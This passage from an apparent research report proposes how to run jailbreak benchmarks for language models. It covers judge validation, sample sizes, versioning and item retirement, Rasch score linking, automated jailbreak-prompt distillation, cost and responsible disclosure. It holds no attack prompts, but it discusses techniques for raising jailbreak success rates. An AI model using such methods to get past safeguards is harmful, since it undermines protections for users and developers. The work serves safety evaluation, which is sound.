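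People still need to check the judges. Beyer and colleagues propose reading about 100 responses for each new method. A team could take 50 that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected, and hide the verdicts from the readers. If the readers disagreed with 10 of the 50 acceptances, an estimated 20% of the accepted responses would be false successes, with a 95% interval from 10% to 34%. That is precise enough to identify a judge as poor as keyword matching, but not to tell whether a five-point difference between attacks is real.

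### How many requests are enough?

Suppose an established attack succeeds on 10% of requests and a new one on 20%, and a team tests each attack on its own set of requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the team needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09+0.16)}{0.01} = 196$$

independent requests per attack. Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 50 requests per attack, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 29%, and with 100 it would be about 52%. Rates near the middle of the scale need more requests. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 384 per attack.

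Testing both attacks on the same requests can reduce the number. The calculation then depends on $d$, the share of requests on which the two attacks get different results:

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[d-(p_2-p_1)^2]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

If the two attacks' results are unrelated, they differ on 26% of requests and $n$ is still 196, although the team now needs 196 requests in total instead of 392. Usually some requests are easier for both attacks. Suppose the new attack succeeds where the old one fails on 12% of requests, and the reverse happens on 2%. Then $d$ is 14%, and

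$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.14-0.01)}{0.01} \approx 102.$$

Duplicate requests increase the number needed. If AdvBench's 520 requests provide only as much information as 104 independent ones, the unpaired comparison needs five times as many requests, or 980 per attack, which is nearly twice the whole list. Drawing more responses to the same request doesn't help, because the number of different requests stays the same.

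A shared set should have at least 200 requests with no near-duplicates. If the steward keeps public and private halves, each half needs at least 200.

### The steward's panel and retirement rules

The steward would publish a dated list of target models, including the anchor and several current open-weight models, and replace the current ones on a schedule. It would also say which scores remain comparable after each change.

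*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, already has versioning rules. It compares each new system with a frozen set of 20 models, chosen from nearly 200 to cover the range from weak to strong. A change from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 may correct errors but leaves scores comparable. A change from 1.0 to 1.1 may alter the set while keeping scores roughly in line, and version 2.0 would start a new scale. A jailbreak steward could use the same numbering and treat a new judge as a new scale until that judge has rescored the saved responses.

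A benchmark's stated difficulty can go out of date within two months. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan whose makers chose questions so that models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, only 29 of the 108 models on its public board were in that range, and 22 were above it. But scores ran from 0% to 91.6%, so the test could still separate models even though the stated range was no longer accurate.

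LiveBench, a general benchmark, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims. Harmful requests need expert review, so replacing them monthly is probably too ambitious. Replacing a quarter of the requests every six months would renew the list in two years, and consecutive versions would still share three-quarters of their requests.

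The steward should retire a request if:

- every attack in the comparison succeeds on it, or every attack fails, in two consecutive versions;
- it is a near-duplicate of another request;
- it was private and has appeared in public;
- major developers disagree about whether a model should refuse it;
- its results run against those of the other requests, and a reviewer finds a fault in it.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives a way to apply the last rule. It calculates the correlation between models' scores on one question and their scores on all the others. For some questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, the correlation was near zero or negative, so some otherwise strong models did worse on them. Maintainers can use this correlation to replace individual questions instead of the whole test.

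The first rule would retire many existing requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety. On three of them, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. The steward should still keep a few very severe requests that every model refuses, because a single failure on one of them would matter. Retired requests would go into a dated archive so others can repeat old experiments.

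### Linking old scores to new ones

Once the requests change, a 40% success rate may mean different things on version 1 and version 2. Linking puts the results on one scale by using requests that appear in both versions.

The Rasch model can estimate attack strength and request difficulty together, with attacks as the test-takers, requests as the questions, and the frozen anchor model as the target. The probability that an attack of strength $\theta$ succeeds on a request of difficulty $\beta$ is $\sigma(\theta-\beta)$. This depends only on the difference between $\theta$ and $\beta$, so each benchmark version needs its own zero point, usually the average strength of the attacks tested on it. If the attacks tested on version 2 are stronger on average, the same request will get a lower difficulty there.

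| Shared request | Difficulty in version 1 | Difficulty in version 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The average difference is 0.8, so the steward adds 0.8 to any strength measured on version 2:

$$\theta_{\text{v1}} = \theta_{\text{v2}} + 0.8.$$

Suppose an older attack had a strength of 0.4 on version 1 and a newer one has a strength of 0.2 on version 2, which equals 1.0 on the version 1 scale. The newer attack is stronger, even though 0.2 is less than 0.4. On request B, the model predicts a success rate of 62% for the newer attack and 48% for the older one.

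One bad shared request can distort the link. If a fourth request had fallen from 1.0 to −1.0, perhaps because authors had tuned their attacks on it, the average difference would rise to 1.1 and every new attack would look too strong. The shared requests should therefore come mainly from the private half, and the steward should investigate any that move much more than the others. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) adds the precaution of dropping shared items whose difficulty estimates are unreliable in either period before calculating the link.

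An old model such as Llama 2 is useful as a fixed target across versions of the benchmark. If the target changed between versions, researchers couldn't tell from the requests shared by both versions whether the attacks had become stronger or the target weaker. The benchmark's steward would then have to rerun some old attacks on each new target.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tried a more elaborate form of linking on tests of general ability. With 100 shared questions per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 or 3 percentage points. But one group of tests needed roughly 100 reference models for reliable results, while 25 were enough for another. A jailbreak steward might have only 20 or 30 attacks.

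*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined two pairs of benchmarks that were linked by six or seven shared models. With so few models, a stretch or compression of the old scale by the new test could be detected reliably only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models. The first links between jailbreak tests would probably be imprecise too, so the steward should publish their margins of error.

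Linking also assumes that all the requests measure the same ability, but Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench's requests don't. When they fitted statistical models to the results of 81 language models, one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests with added context and copyright requests predicted unseen results better than any with a single ability. They compared language models, not attacks, but PAIR's unusual success with copyrighted text suggests that attacks vary in a similar way. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend testing different kinds of harm separately. The steward should therefore link each type of request separately, which requires more shared requests.

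If there are too few for that, the steward could follow the simpler advice in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026), which is to run some of the same systems under both versions when continuity matters and otherwise treat the two sets of scores as separate.

### Renewing a jailbreak benchmark automatically

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated part of the steward's work. They started with 200 HarmBench requests and used published attacks and four small open models, including Llama 2, to turn them into a large pool of jailbreak prompts. They then selected the 500 prompts that worked on the most of these models. Testing a new model requires only these 500 prompts, because the compute-intensive search is already done.

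On ten other models, the selected single-turn prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the pool and 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests. The selected prompts succeeded only 7% of the time on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist jailbreaks, so success on ordinary models may be weak evidence of success on well-defended ones.

A higher success rate didn't make the benchmark better at telling models apart. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as separated if the 95% intervals for their success rates didn't overlap. The most successful prompts separated 32 of the 45 pairs of models, while the plain requests separated 34. Selecting the best prompts for each request in turn gave a lower success rate of 73.3% but separated 38 pairs. A steward who wants to compare models should prefer this method.

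Zhang and colleagues also generated a new benchmark without any of the original prompts. Only four of the 45 pairs changed order, which is encouraging. But they used the same requests and attacks, so this doesn't show how well the benchmark would hold up after several years of updates. They compared only rankings, so a score of 80% might not mean the same thing on both versions.

The method renews the attack prompts but leaves the underlying requests public and unchanged. It also tests models against known attacks, whereas an attack paper has to evaluate a new one. Such a paper could use the 500 prompts as a strong baseline that takes little compute.

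### Recalibrating the judge

The judge needs regular checks even if the steward changes nothing, because a provider may change the model behind it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, in essay marking, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. The researchers also lost access to another model version during the study. Marking the same 20 essays again caught four of the five shifts. Between 30 and 100 essays with human marks were enough to correct most of the error that calibration could remove. Asking a judge several times made its scores steadier but no more accurate.

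A jailbreak steward would probably need more than 20 responses, since a yes-or-no verdict gives less information than a detailed score. It could keep 300 human-labeled responses, rescore them before every release, and add responses from each new target and type of attack. An open-weight judge would be safer than a commercial one because the steward could keep a copy.

### What has been tried

| Part of the practice | Where researchers have tried it | Use with jailbreaks |
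|---|---|---|
| Plain requests with the attack's budget | Luo and Han | Tried |
| Regenerated attack prompts | Zhang and colleagues | Tried, for rating models |
| Frozen panel with rules for versions | *JP-TL-Bench* | Proposal |
| Linking through shared items | Habba and colleagues | Proposal |
| Repeated scoring of a fixed set to check the judge | *LLM Judges as Raters* | Proposal |

MLCommons already publishes numbered versions of its jailbreak benchmark, but it hasn't linked the scores between versions. The private half of the proposal is the least tested, because authors would have to give their attack code to the steward, who would run it on requests the authors had never seen. That would take staff and computing time for every paper.

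### Cost and changing models

Comparing a new attack with two older ones and the plain requests, with 25 responses per request in each case, would take up to 20,000 responses from a deployed system. At 500 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens, which would cost $100 at a price of $10 per million output tokens. Long prompts, hidden reasoning and the judge could multiply this several times, but many groups could still afford it. Attacks that need hundreds of attempts would cost much more.

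Shorter tests could help with routine monitoring. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) chose each request according to how the model had answered the previous ones. Ten requests chosen this way estimated a model's full HarmBench score more accurately than ten random ones. With 50 requests, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They sent requests without jailbreaks, so the method might not shorten tests as much for attack papers.

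The same team's work could help detect unannounced changes to commercial models. They sent 500 selected prompts to 16 API services and compared the answers with earlier records. This comparison correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A research group could run a check like this before and after its experiment. It should also alternate between the old and new attacks over the same days, so that an unannounced update is likely to affect both. If the provider later withdraws the model, other researchers will still have the saved responses and the results on the anchor.

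### Usage terms and disclosure

Even with a shared protocol, researchers would need a provider's permission to run tests that break its rules. Developers could let named accounts send harmful test requests, keep a model version available for several months and report whether a filter or the model refused each request. These accounts would need to have the same filters as ordinary customers' accounts, or the results wouldn't apply to the product customers use. Access also shouldn't depend on the developer's approval of the findings, because a company could then exclude its critics.

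Authors could agree on a publication date with developers when they first report an attack. They would test the system before disclosure and again after any fix, as He and Li did with a newer model, and publish both results. Meanwhile, they could give the prompts and saved responses to the steward, who could check the original result even if nobody could reproduce it on the patched system.

### Secrecy and overfitting

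When the steward retired private requests, it would publish them with their results and human labels so outsiders could find mistakes, though possibly two years late. Until then, it should publish the judge's error rates and statistics for each request without revealing the request's text.

A commercial provider can see every prompt it receives, so the steward should use the private half only on models it runs itself. For deployed systems, it could issue small batches of new requests and retire each batch after use.

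Researchers will tune their attacks to any standard that affects publication. The private half would reveal this tuning. If an attack succeeded on 60% of 200 public requests and 40% of 200 private ones of similar difficulty, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The steward should also limit how often each group can submit an attack, because repeated scores would gradually reveal what works on the private half. Changing the panel would make it harder to tune attacks to particular targets.

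Conferences could enforce much of this with a short checklist covering the dates of tests, the plain-request baseline, the response budget, the saved responses and the human check of the judge. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for one such requirement, the release of item-level data. Reviewers could ask for results on the current panel but not for extra results on Vicuna, and mechanism studies would be exempt. Conferences could also accept new versions of a maintained benchmark as publications, which would give academics a career reason to do the steward's work.
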